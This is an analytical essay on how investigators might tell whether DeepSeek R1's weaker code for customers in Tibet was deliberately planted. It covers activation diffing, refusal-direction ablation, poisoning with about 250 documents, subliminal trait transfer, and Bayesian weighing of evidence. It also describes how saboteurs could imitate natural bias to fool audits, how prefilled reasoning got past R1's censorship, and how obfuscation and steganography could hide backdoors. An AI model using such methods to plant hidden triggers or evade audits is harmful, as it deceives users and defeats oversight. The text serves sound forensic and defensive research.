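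Other comparisons return false leads along with real ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored 512 texts from the model with the hidden Harry Potter behavior. The only relevant text ranked second, between two meaningless fragments of numbers. An investigator who didn't already know about the behavior would have had no reason to prefer that text.

One can also compare the weights themselves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, gave every weight i a suspicion score

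rᵢ = δᵢ² / Hᵢ

where δᵢ is how far the weight moved during later training and Hᵢ is how sharply the model's error on clean data curves as that weight changes. In ordinary training, weights with a larger H tend to move further, so a high r marks a weight that moved more than clean data would explain. Moving the suspicious weights back toward their earlier values, followed by a little clean training, reduced the success of a trigger word in BERT from 98.7 to 31.8 percent. The same procedure repaired a bias, raising the accuracy it had depressed from 43.8 to 85.1 percent.

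That is good news for an engineer and little help to an accuser. Zhang and colleagues say that such behavior can enter a model "maliciously or unconsciously", and their score treats both cases alike. (In their experiments, they planted the bias as well as the backdoor.)

### Comparing models from different countries

Few investigators have a clean earlier version of the model they suspect. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared unrelated models instead. They trained one dictionary of features on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and reserved 5 percent of the features for each model alone.

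One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it produce propaganda, and turning the feature down made it answer more truthfully. Steering Llama along the same direction had almost no effect. The feature appeared in every repetition of the training, but narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's status, appeared in only some. Qwen also had a feature for Falun Gong, but changing it had no consistent effect on what the model wrote.

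Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism, and turning it up changed a balanced answer into one asserting American superiority. Meta has no known reason to have trained Llama for this, so the feature probably came from its training text. Chinese developers, however, have a legal reason to train for political loyalty. If the two features do have different origins, a distinct internal feature that controls a political slant is not evidence that someone planted the slant. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

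The researchers found a similar party feature in a second Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This is limited confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, which may already have had the feature. The researchers also note that most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Nobody has yet tested whether turning down the party feature makes Qwen's code equally secure for American and Chinese customers, although the feature's effect on censorship suggests the experiment is feasible.

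### How often these audits are wrong

The published success rates look impressive until one asks about false accusations:

| Audit | Success on models with planted behavior | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, scanner | 36 of 41 (fixed sentence), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | None in 13 clean models |
| Minder and colleagues, agent with activation differences | 30 of 33 | No figure |
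| Minder and colleagues, agent with questions only | 39 percent | No figure |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (*AuditBench*), agent with its best tool | 58 percent of attempts | No figure |

The agents that Minder and colleagues used, like the *AuditBench* investigator, were told that each model had something to find, so they would presumably report a suspicion about R1 too.

There were no false alarms among the thirteen clean models, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent. More importantly, none of the audits in the table reports a false-alarm rate for models with a strong learned bias.

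### Cutting the path from the cue to the flaw

The most informative internal test would intervene on the model. Under the spillover explanation, the word "Tibet" activates a tendency to refuse or a negative association, which makes the code worse. Under the covert trigger explanation, "Tibet" may make the code worse through a separate mechanism. If the investigator suppresses the refusal tendency or negative association and the gap in code quality closes, the flaw depended on what was suppressed.

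To find the refusal direction, the investigator averages R1's activations over requests it refuses, subtracts the average over requests it accepts, and scales the result to length one. Call this direction r. Removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (h · r) r

so the edited activation has no component along r. The investigator applies this edit throughout the model while it writes programs for customers in Tibet and in Nepal.

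The refused requests used to compute r should have nothing to do with China. If they were about Tibetan independence, r would contain part of the concept of Tibet, and removing it could close the gap only because the model no longer represented the customer's location. Requests for help with explosives are a safer choice. The edited model should still be able to say that Lhasa is in Tibet.

The invented figures below start from R1's matched flaw rates and show three possible results:

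| Model | Nepal | Tibet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.8 percent | 27.2 percent | 4.4 |
| Edited, flaw used the refusal direction | 23.0 percent | 23.4 percent | 0.4 |
| Edited, flaw used another route | 23.0 percent | 27.3 percent | 4.3 |
| Edited, model damaged | 41.0 percent | 41.5 percent | 0.5 |

In the second row, about 91 percent of the effect passed through the refusal direction. In the last row, the gap also closes, but only because the edit made the model write bad code for everyone. Lamparth and Reuel saw an extreme form of this in their small models, where averaging out the first attention module removed both the planted switch and the models' ability to produce coherent output.

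The investigator therefore needs an equally disruptive edit for comparison. Minder and colleagues point out that removing a random direction is too mild, because most random directions play little part in the model's computation. They instead used the difference between two activations that the model had produced. If removing r closes the Tibet gap and removing several such differences leaves it in place, the effect is specific to the refusal direction. As with the censored copies of a clean model, this test takes about 2,900 programs for each customer and version, or nearly 12,000 in all.

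The same experiment works for other directions. One candidate is the negative association, which the investigator could estimate by comparing activations for hated and well-liked groups. Another is a hostile persona. According to Minder and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that "persona features" can control emergent misalignment. If such a feature causes R1's flaws, turning it down should improve the code for Tibetan customers.

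It would be safer to find these directions in a model that nobody suspects. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for flattery from Llama, translated it through their shared dictionary, and used it to make Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

If removing r closes the gap, the result fits spillover, but planted behavior could also produce it, even if the developer didn't intend that. Minder and colleagues cite research that later training mostly adjusts abilities a model already has and seldom creates new ones. The names of banned groups already push R1 toward refusing. Training it to write bad code for those groups might only strengthen the link between that reaction and the quality of the code. The sabotage would then depend on the refusal direction, so removing r would close the gap in this case too.

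If the gap survives, a covert trigger becomes somewhat more likely, but so does an association from pretraining between Tibet and poor code, which could also produce the gap without refusal. The edit may also have failed to disable refusal. *LLM Forensics* found many features that tracked the trigger closely but had no effect when removed, and r may be only one of several directions involved in refusal. Before claiming that the gap arises by a route separate from refusal, the investigator should find that route and show that blocking it closes the gap.

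Testing models whose flaws have a known origin could reduce this ambiguity. The investigator would remove r from two groups of copies of a clean model: copies that had learned to refuse questions about Tibet and wrote worse code as a result, and copies with a planted flaw of the same size. If the removal closed the gap in nearly all of the first group and few of the second, the result for R1 would be evidence about whether its flaw was planted. If it closed the gap in both groups, the test would show how the flaw works but not whether anyone intended it. None of the studies discussed here has made this comparison.

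### Reasoning traces

R1 and several newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than activations. Booz Allen calls such traces the "single most direct evidence" of how a developer's policies affect a model's output. Before DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to build a web application for a Falun Gong organization, it wrote that Falun Gong "is banned in China" and that it would be better to decline. This is good evidence that the refusal came from a restriction on the topic.

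Reasoning traces are much weaker evidence about flawed code. Booz Allen claims that some models cite a rule and then quietly degrade the program, but none of the traces in its appendix contains a plan to do so. The trace for MiniMax M2.5's air-defense program comes closest. Booz Allen says that the model cited its training rule "verbatim", but only MiniMax can confirm that, because a language model can also generate a plausible rule and put it in quotation marks.

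Kimi K2.5 justified refusals by referring to Chinese law, but its vulnerability score did not rise for an American agency, so a restriction can appear in a model's reasoning without affecting its code. Reasoning traces would help most with Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest gap in Booz Allen's study, but its reasoning was only partly available.

Even a complete reasoning trace is more text from the same model, not a record of the computation that produced the program, so a cue can influence the code without appearing in the trace. R1's censored political answers came with no reasoning at all. A saboteur could hide a cue's influence on code by training the model on flawed programs whose written reasoning looked normal.

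The investigator can test whether R1's written reasoning causes the extra flaws by swapping the customer's location after R1 has planned the program. R1 would first plan a program for a customer in Nepal. The investigator would then replace "Nepal" with "Tibet" throughout the prompt and the plan, and let R1 write the code. For a second set of programs, R1 would plan for a customer in Tibet, and the investigator would change "Tibet" to "Nepal" before R1 wrote the code. If the extra flaws appear in the programs first planned for Tibet, they arise in the written reasoning, and the investigator can look there for the decision that caused them. If they appear in the programs where the name was changed to "Tibet", the written reasoning isn't the cause.

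If R1 repeatedly wrote that it would leave out the login check because the customer was Tibetan, that would link the cue to the flaw better than any probe. It still would not prove that DeepSeek wanted the flaw, because a model with emergent misalignment might write the same thing. An unusual phrase that recurred word for word across many traces would be more useful, because the investigator could search for it in the training data.

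## Tracing the behavior through training records and related models

Only DeepSeek can search R1's training data for such a phrase. But an outsider can estimate when R1 acquired the gap by testing other models that share part of its training history. The timing narrows down the cause, because censorship training cannot explain a gap that existed before post-training.

### Dating the gap

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Suppose there are 16 checkpoints, and the gap appears at one of them and remains in all later ones. An investigator can find that checkpoint in four tests by testing one in the middle each time and discarding the half where the gap cannot have started. Each matched Tibet comparison takes about 3,000 programs, so the search takes about 12,000. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so the investigator should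 repeat the test on both sides of the checkpoint where the search ends.

DeepSeek has not published checkpoints from the middle of R1's training, but it has published two related models. V3-Base is the pretrained model that DeepSeek used to build both V3 and R1. R1-Zero also started from V3-Base, but DeepSeek trained it mainly by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it example answers. A base model continues a text rather than following instructions, so the investigator would name the customer in a comment at the top of a program file and let each model write the rest. If V3-Base writes worse code below a comment that mentions Tibet, the gap comes from pretraining. If only R1 does, the likelier source is the example answers or the later tuning, neither of which R1-Zero received.

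Behaviors can originate at different stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) scored models on many cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions, and compared which models had similar biases. It found that pretraining was the main cause of these biases and that randomness in training added a little variation. R1's censorship seems to have come after pretraining, since V3 shares R1's pretraining but censors far less. A gap in code quality could originate at either stage.

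Models of different sizes from one developer usually share much of their training data, so a gap that comes from the data should appear in all of them, though not equally. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with political influence campaigns, shows how much the size of a gap can vary between such models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 percent of those involving factual claims critical of China, a drop of 78 points. The drop for V4 Pro was 55 points. DeepSeek presumably wanted to censor both models, so a difference of this size doesn't mean that someone singled one out.

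Later versions are weaker evidence of the gap's origin. If the gap is absent from versions released after CrowdStrike's report, DeepSeek may have fixed it deliberately or removed it by changing the training data for other reasons. If it remains, the new model may have learned it from R1's answers.

| Where the gap appears | Likely source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Pretraining text | Whether someone poisoned the text |
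| Only after post-training | Example answers, ratings or rewards | Whether anyone intended it |
| In every size | Data the models share | Who supplied the data |
| In one size only | That model's own training, or chance | Whether a new test confirms it |
| In later versions too | Reused data or answers | Whether the developer knew |
| In copies built on another company's model | The suspect's answers, or the other company's model | Which of the two |

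These comparisons work only if the models run under the same conditions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to two versions of R1. One version's answers consistently differed from those of the baseline models, but those of the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable.

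Quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, can change how a model behaves. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama-based version of R1 from which Perplexity had removed the censorship. The model answered freely at normal precision, but refusals in line with Communist Party positions returned after quantization. An investigator should therefore run the published weights directly, with the same precision and prompt format for every model.

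### A Llama model trained on R1's answers

CrowdStrike reported that the Llama model DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed coding biases similar to R1's and often stronger. Since Meta made the original Llama, these biases must come from Llama itself, from DeepSeek's training, or from the way CrowdStrike measured them.

A measurement error could easily affect both models, because CrowdStrike used the same judge for each. If that judge marks down code that mentions Tibet, it would find a similar gap in both models, and in Western models too. CrowdStrike has not published the Western models' flaw rates with the cues. One of those models, which is unnamed but has 70 billion parameters and no separate reasoning step, could be Llama 3.3, which Rager and colleagues identify as the model from which DeepSeek made its copy. If so, CrowdStrike already has the figures that would show whether Llama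 was biased before it learned from R1.

Outsiders can run a stronger test, because DeepSeek made two of its six distilled models from Llama and four from Alibaba's Qwen. The investigator would measure the gap in one model from each family before and after the training on R1's answers. The figures below are invented gaps in percentage points:

| Model | If Llama was already biased | If R1's answers carried the bias |
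|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 5 | 1 |
| Llama trained on R1's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Original Qwen | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 1 | 5 |

The investigator would need about 23,000 programs in all to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.4-point rise in either family. Qwen may have a political gap of its own, so the test compares each copy with its original. A Llama model trained on an American model's reasoning would be a useful control, because learning to reason also changes how a model writes code.

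If R1's answers carried the bias, it may have been visible in them. Naseh and colleagues note that DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the copies. Suppose 1,000 of them were programs for customers in Tibet, written with R1's flaw rate of 27.2 percent instead of 22.8. That would add only 44 flawed programs, and a copy that imitated R1 perfectly would have a gap of 4.4 points, no larger. The figure of 1,000 is a generous estimate, since few ordinary programming requests mention Tibet.

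A model that writes worse code could still show a larger gap from the same bias. The change in odds that raises a flaw rate from 22.8 to 27.2 percent, a gap of 4.4 points, would raise a rate of 40 percent to 45.8 percent, a gap of 5.8 points. If CrowdStrike published the distilled model's flaw rate without any cue, readers could check this.

R1's answers could also have passed on an attitude rather than flawed code. Naseh and colleagues reproduce a case in which a distilled model, asked about Tiananmen Square, introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and refused to answer. The name would not have come from the original Llama and Qwen models, so the distilled model must have learned it from DeepSeek's data. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the data also included some censored answers.

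Studies disagree about how much censorship the copies learned. Naseh and colleagues found it in only 0.15 percent of the Llama copy's answers, which counted against the idea that censorship training damaged the code. Rager and colleagues found much more in the same model. They started its reasoning with phrases such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics" and collected the topics it listed. Then they made six ordinary requests about each topic, without that opening, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half. The model refused many topics that the Chinese government censors, and in a sample of its refusals, 96 percent had empty reasoning.

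The way the researchers started the model's answers might explain the conflict. Naseh and colleagues got past R1's censorship on about 98 percent of their prompts by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. Software that automatically opens the reasoning section could have a similar effect and hide the censorship. If Rager and colleagues are right, the Llama copy kept more of R1's political training than the 0.15 percent figure suggests, and its biased code is weaker evidence against the spillover explanation.

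### Bias carried by harmless text

A model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed everything but the numbers from its answers. A second model trained on the lists came to prefer owls.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation, which depends on the teacher and student models starting from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student on those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it develops a preference for owls too.

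A conditional behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, and it did so 95.5 percent of the time. They then trained student models on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's.

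These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which hold more information than the numbers alone. A student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate peaked at 17 percent. The teacher and student shared a base model in both experiments.

R1 and Llama do not share a base model, and hidden transfer between unrelated models is much weaker. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student.

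Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, mainly on small base models' preferences for animals. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14 percent did. Among the students that exceeded every control, the typical rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they came from different families.

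Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues observed it after updating all the weights of a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also failed to find the effect in Llama 3.1, and saw it weaken or vanish in Qwen when they tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

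Hidden transfer is therefore a poor explanation for a bias that was often stronger in Llama than in R1. It remains possible, because R1's answers were prose and code rather than numbers, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a study in which ordinary text transferred a trait between model families. Tang and colleagues also found that the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, though some of these pairs were different sizes of model from one family. But CrowdStrike describes the Llama copy as trained on R1's responses, not its probabilities.

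Hidden transfer is more plausible between DeepSeek's own models. If the company trained another copy of V3-Base on R1's answers, the new model could inherit R1's gap even if those answers included no flawed programs and never mentioned Tibet. So finding the same gap in several DeepSeek models would not show that the company planted it more than once.

If the gap in the Llama copy is real, it slightly favors an innocent cause. Llama could already have had a common association from web text, and political answers could have passed on a negative attitude. A narrow covert trigger would be harder to pass on to a different base model, because DeepSeek would have had to include examples of it or rely on a weak hidden effect.

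### What the training data would show

An investigator with access to R1's training data could search it for programs whose prompts mention Tibet and compare their flaws with those in similar programs for other customers. If the data contained many matched pairs in which the program for Nepal was secure and the one for Tibet was insecure, that would be strong evidence that someone planted the behavior.

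Even a clear link between the cue and flawed code could be accidental. If DeepSeek had an older model write the examples, and that model already wrote worse code for Tibet, the new data would contain the same bias even if no one intended it. The investigator also needs the instructions given to whoever produced the examples, the files' change history, and the code that calculated the rewards. An instruction to weaken programs for certain customers would be far better evidence of intent than the programs themselves.

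When the dataset is too large to read, data attribution can help to find the examples that influenced a particular answer. One simple method estimates how much a training step on example z changed the model's error L on a flawed program f:

change in L(f) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(f)

Here η is the step size, and each ∇L lists how the error changes as each weight changes. If the two lists point in similar directions, their product is positive, so training on z reduced the error on f and made the model more likely to write that program. Adding the estimates from several checkpoints gives a score for each example.

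The training examples with the highest scores for a flawed payment page would probably be other payment pages. The investigator should therefore calculate scores for many flawed programs written for Tibet and for Nepal, and look for training examples that score highly only for the Tibet programs. The scores are approximations, so the investigator should also retrain a model without the suspicious examples and see whether the gap closes. Retraining a model of R1's size would be very expensive, but the investigator could get a first answer by using a smaller model trained on the same data.

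Subliminal learning shows another limit of this method. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, and student models in their Pythia experiments still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference. An attribution method might correctly identify such lists as influential, but nobody could see a preference for owls in any one of them, because the preference was in the number frequencies across thousands of lists.

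Published weights cannot replace these records, because weights are the combined result of every training step, and many different datasets could produce the same 4.4-point gap. Tulu 3's developers published its safety training data, which covers 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. Rager and colleagues' search recovered 31 of them. If Tulu 3 refuses a harmless request of some other kind, anyone can check that its safety data does not cover such requests.

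If DeepSeek published its data now, outsiders would still have to check that it was complete, because a company with something to hide could remove the few examples that caused the gap. They could check by retraining the model on the published data several times. If the retrained models lacked the gap, something would probably be missing from the data.

### Poisoning by an outsider

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough.

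For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, large models are not much harder to poison, because developers collect more text for them from the public web, where anyone can publish.

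So even if a behavior in R1 was planted, that would not prove that DeepSeek planted it. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, a prankster, or a rival trying to discredit the company could have put the documents online. Souly and colleagues also backdoored Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 during fine-tuning, and they note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

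Planting the Tibet gap would be harder than making a model output gibberish. An attacker can choose a trigger that hardly appears in other text, but "Tibet" appears in a great many harmless documents, which would weaken any link to bad code. The attacker would also have to produce working programs with subtle flaws, and the effect would have to survive post-training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a model write slightly worse code for a well-known place.

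Related models can help test for outside poisoning. If the poisoned documents were on the public web, other developers probably collected them too, and their models should show the gap regardless of model size. The gap should be absent from models whose training data ends before the documents appeared. Archived web pages might show when the documents went online and who published them.

A gap found only in DeepSeek's models would point to data that only DeepSeek used, but a contractor could have supplied that data. On the other hand, a developer that wanted deniability could publish the poisoned documents itself under another name. The files would show how the behavior got into the model, but investigators would need other evidence to determine who was responsible.

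### Cases that code or admissions settled

In several disputes about AI products, outsiders learned that someone had made a product treat certain users, topics or names differently. None of these disputes involved a trigger in a model's weights.

The concealed check for users in China was in Claude Code, the program that developers install to work with Anthropic's model. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a developer found it by reverse-engineering the program. China's industry ministry then warned in its vulnerability database that several versions released between April and June 2026 sent sensitive information to remote servers without users' consent. It advised users to remove or upgrade the program.

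The Anthropic employee said the check was an experiment against abuse. Global Times finds this unconvincing and asks why the company hid the function if that was its only aim. The concealment makes an accident implausible, but it fits both accounts, since a check for abuse works better when abusers do not know about it. The code and the employee's statement established that the condition was deliberate, but its purpose and the question of consent remained in dispute.

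In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It then published Grok's system prompts. xAI's statement established that the change was deliberate, but outsiders could not verify that nobody had approved it.

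In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a few other names. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's API did not get the error, so the cause was a filter in the app rather than the models' weights. Another blocked name belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims about him, so at least some of the blocks were probably deliberate.

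Investigators could settle these cases because the conditions were in a program, a prompt and a filter, which people can read, date and switch off. Grok's behavior also changed suddenly without a new model release, so the cause was probably outside the weights. R1's published weights have not changed since January 2025, and they contain no record of who added what.

Conditions in code and prompts are much easier to find than triggers planted in weights, so they would make up most of the confirmed cases even if planted triggers were common. The confirmed cases therefore do not show that developers never plant triggers in weights.

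For R1, the equivalent evidence would be DeepSeek's data files, reward code and internal messages, or a statement from someone who worked on them. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Chinese regulators may therefore have access to records that would answer the question, but a foreign investigator would probably need a leak, a witness or DeepSeek's cooperation.

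## Combining the evidence into a judgment of intent

Without DeepSeek's records or a witness, an investigator has only indirect evidence of whether R1's behavior was planted. Most of that evidence fits several explanations, but fits some better than others. Probability theory provides a way to combine it.

### How much a disparity proves

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to revise a probability, and the calculation is simplest when the probability is written as odds. A probability of 1 percent equals odds of 1 to 99.

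odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In this example with invented figures, 1 percent of models have a planted trigger (the prior), and a test finds a disparity in 90 percent of those models and 50 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 50 = 1.8, so finding a disparity raises the odds that a model has a planted trigger from 1:99 to 1.8:99, and the probability from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent.

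Counting models gives the same answer. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a planted trigger, and 90 of those show a disparity. Of the 9,900 models with nothing planted, 4,950 also show a disparity. Only 90 of the 5,040 models with a disparity therefore have a planted trigger.

To reach a probability of 50 percent, the investigator would need evidence with a combined ratio of 99. The requirement depends heavily on the prior:

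| Prior | After a disparity (ratio 1.8) | Ratio needed for 50 percent | Ratio needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.18 percent | 999 | about 19,000 |
| 1 percent | 1.8 percent | 99 | about 1,900 |
| 10 percent | 17 percent | 9 | 171 |
| 30 percent | 44 percent | 2.3 | 44 |

Nobody has measured the prior. The confirmed cases of deliberate conditions involved code, prompts and filters, so they are weak evidence of how often developers plant triggers in weights. Two people who see the same tests can therefore reach different conclusions in good faith because one of them thinks worse of the Chinese government. The investigator should report the likelihood ratio separately from the prior, so that readers can apply their own prior. A reader who has already raised their prior because of CrowdStrike's report should not count it again as evidence.

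If outsiders were responsible for a quarter of planted triggers, a 50 percent probability that a trigger was planted would mean only a 37.5 percent probability that the developer planted it.

### Choosing the right alternative

The 50 percent figure for unplanted models is an average over several innocent explanations, and it is easy to go wrong by considering only one of them. Suppose an investigator removes the refusal direction from a model and the gap in its code survives. Using invented figures again, and leaving out all but two of the innocent explanations, the result changes the probabilities as follows:

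| Explanation | Before the test | Chance that the gap survives | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 1 percent | 80 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Spillover from censorship | 49.5 percent | 10 percent | 10.9 percent |
| Association from pretraining | 49.5 percent | 80 percent | 87.3 percent |

The result is about 1.8 times as probable under planting as under the two innocent explanations combined, for which its probability averages 45 percent. An accuser might report a ratio of 8 by comparing planting with spillover alone. Nearly all the probability that spillover loses goes to the pretraining association, which was far more likely than planting before the result.

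### Combining several tests

If tests are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose a narrow, exploitable kind of flaw dominates in 50 percent of planted models and 10 percent of the others, a ratio of 5. Suppose also that an internal test flags 55 percent of planted models and 5 percent of the others, a ratio of 11. If a model shows the disparity, which has a ratio of 1.8, as well as the narrow flaw, and the internal test flags it, the combined ratio is 1.8 × 5 × 11 = 99. That raises the probability that the model is planted from a prior of 1 percent to 50 percent.

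Independence here means that, within each group of models, planted and unplanted, a positive result on one test does not make a positive result on another more likely. Tests of language models often violate this condition. Suppose two tests each flag 90 percent of planted models and 30 percent of unplanted ones. Each has a ratio of 90 / 30 = 3, and multiplying the two gives 9. But if both tests use the same judge, and it marks down answers containing the word "Tibet", they will tend to be wrong about the same models. Suppose that, among the models the first test flagged, the second flags 95 percent of the planted ones and 80 percent of the unplanted ones. The second test then adds a factor of only 95 / 80, or about 1.2, and the combined ratio is about 3.6.

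CrowdStrike's results for R1 and for the Llama model trained on R1's answers have this weakness, because the firm scored both with one judge. Booz Allen and Hirundo used different tasks and scoring methods for Qwen3-Coder, so their results together are better evidence that a disparity exists. But further measurements of the disparity cannot raise the ratio for planting above 1.8 in the example, because 1.8 is the ratio when the disparity is certain, and a higher ratio would require a different kind of evidence.

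The investigator must also count the tests that found nothing. If the internal test in the example is negative, its ratio is 45 / 95, or about 0.47. The combined ratio then falls from 99 to about 4.3, and the probability of planting falls from 50 percent to about 4 percent. An accuser who left out the negative result would report a combined ratio of 9 and a probability of about 8 percent.

Nobody knows the ratios well either. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught five of six models that wrote insecure code and flagged none of 13 clean ones, so a naive calculation gives an infinite ratio. With the highest plausible false-alarm rate, 21 percent, the ratio is only about 4. If the detection rate is also at the low end of the plausible range for a test on six models, the ratio is about 2, and models with a strong learned bias could lower it further.

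### When the saboteur imitates natural bias

The ratio of 5 for the narrow flaw holds only if saboteurs don't try to avoid that flaw. If half of them imitate learned bias so well that the narrow flaw dominates in only 10 percent of their models, it dominates in 30 percent of all planted models, and the ratio drops to 3. If all of them do, the ratio is 1 and the test gives no evidence of intent.

Good imitation also makes a negative result less reassuring. The likelihood ratio for finding no narrow flaw is 50 / 90, or about 0.56, if no saboteur imitates learned bias, 0.78 if half of them do, and 1 if all do. A government that suspects a skilled opponent therefore cannot be much reassured by a clean result. But it also cannot treat the lack of evidence as a sign of skilled sabotage, because a positive and a negative result on the same test cannot both raise the probability of sabotage.

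### What the theory rules out

More data and better tests would make the ratios more accurate, but there are limits to what any test can distinguish. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* treats planted triggers and natural cues alike as features, meaning yes-or-no properties of an input, and concludes that telling them apart requires assumptions about the data.

Existing defenses make four kinds of assumption, and each can fail. Some defenses assume that planted examples form a separate group in the model's activations, but an attacker who knows about the defense can prevent this. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. Some assume that planted examples do not help the model with clean data, but an attacker can plant a trigger in examples that keep their correct labels. Still others assume that every feature a model needs occurs in more clean examples than the attacker could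 alter, but real datasets contain many useful features that occur only a few times.

The paper's own method assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k such examples. The feature's strength is the change from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To illustrate the definition, the researchers put a small red square on 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, and gave all of those images the same label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to see how the output changed with the number of marked images. Their detection method flags the examples that contain the strongest feature, on the assumption that this feature is the planted trigger. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would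 make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one.

The strongest feature may be natural, so finding it does not establish intent. A saboteur who wanted a gap of only a few points would also violate the assumption that the planted feature is the strongest. The matched comparison between Tibet and Nepal also assumes that a model with nothing planted would treat the two places alike. An investigator can defend that assumption and test it in other models, but still has to assume something. A written instruction or a file history can still show what someone wanted, because the result applies only to inferences from the data and the model.

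Cryptographers have derived a different limit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The consultancy secretly builds the model so that small changes to an applicant's details, such as salary or address, guarantee approval. In the simplest version, the model checks the last digits of its input for a password. Anyone who read the model would find the password and could use it.

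Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a builder can avoid both problems if the buyer can only send inputs and see answers. According to Kalavasis and colleagues' summary, the construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The buyer then cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help the buyer make another. The method works for any deep learning model. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from buyers who can read all the weights, but only in certain simple models. The proofs assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

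Kalavasis and colleagues extended the second result to deep networks, provided the developer obfuscates the network after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They assume a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation. For language models, they also need a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and think it unlikely that anyone can hide a backdoor from a reader of the weights under every training method.

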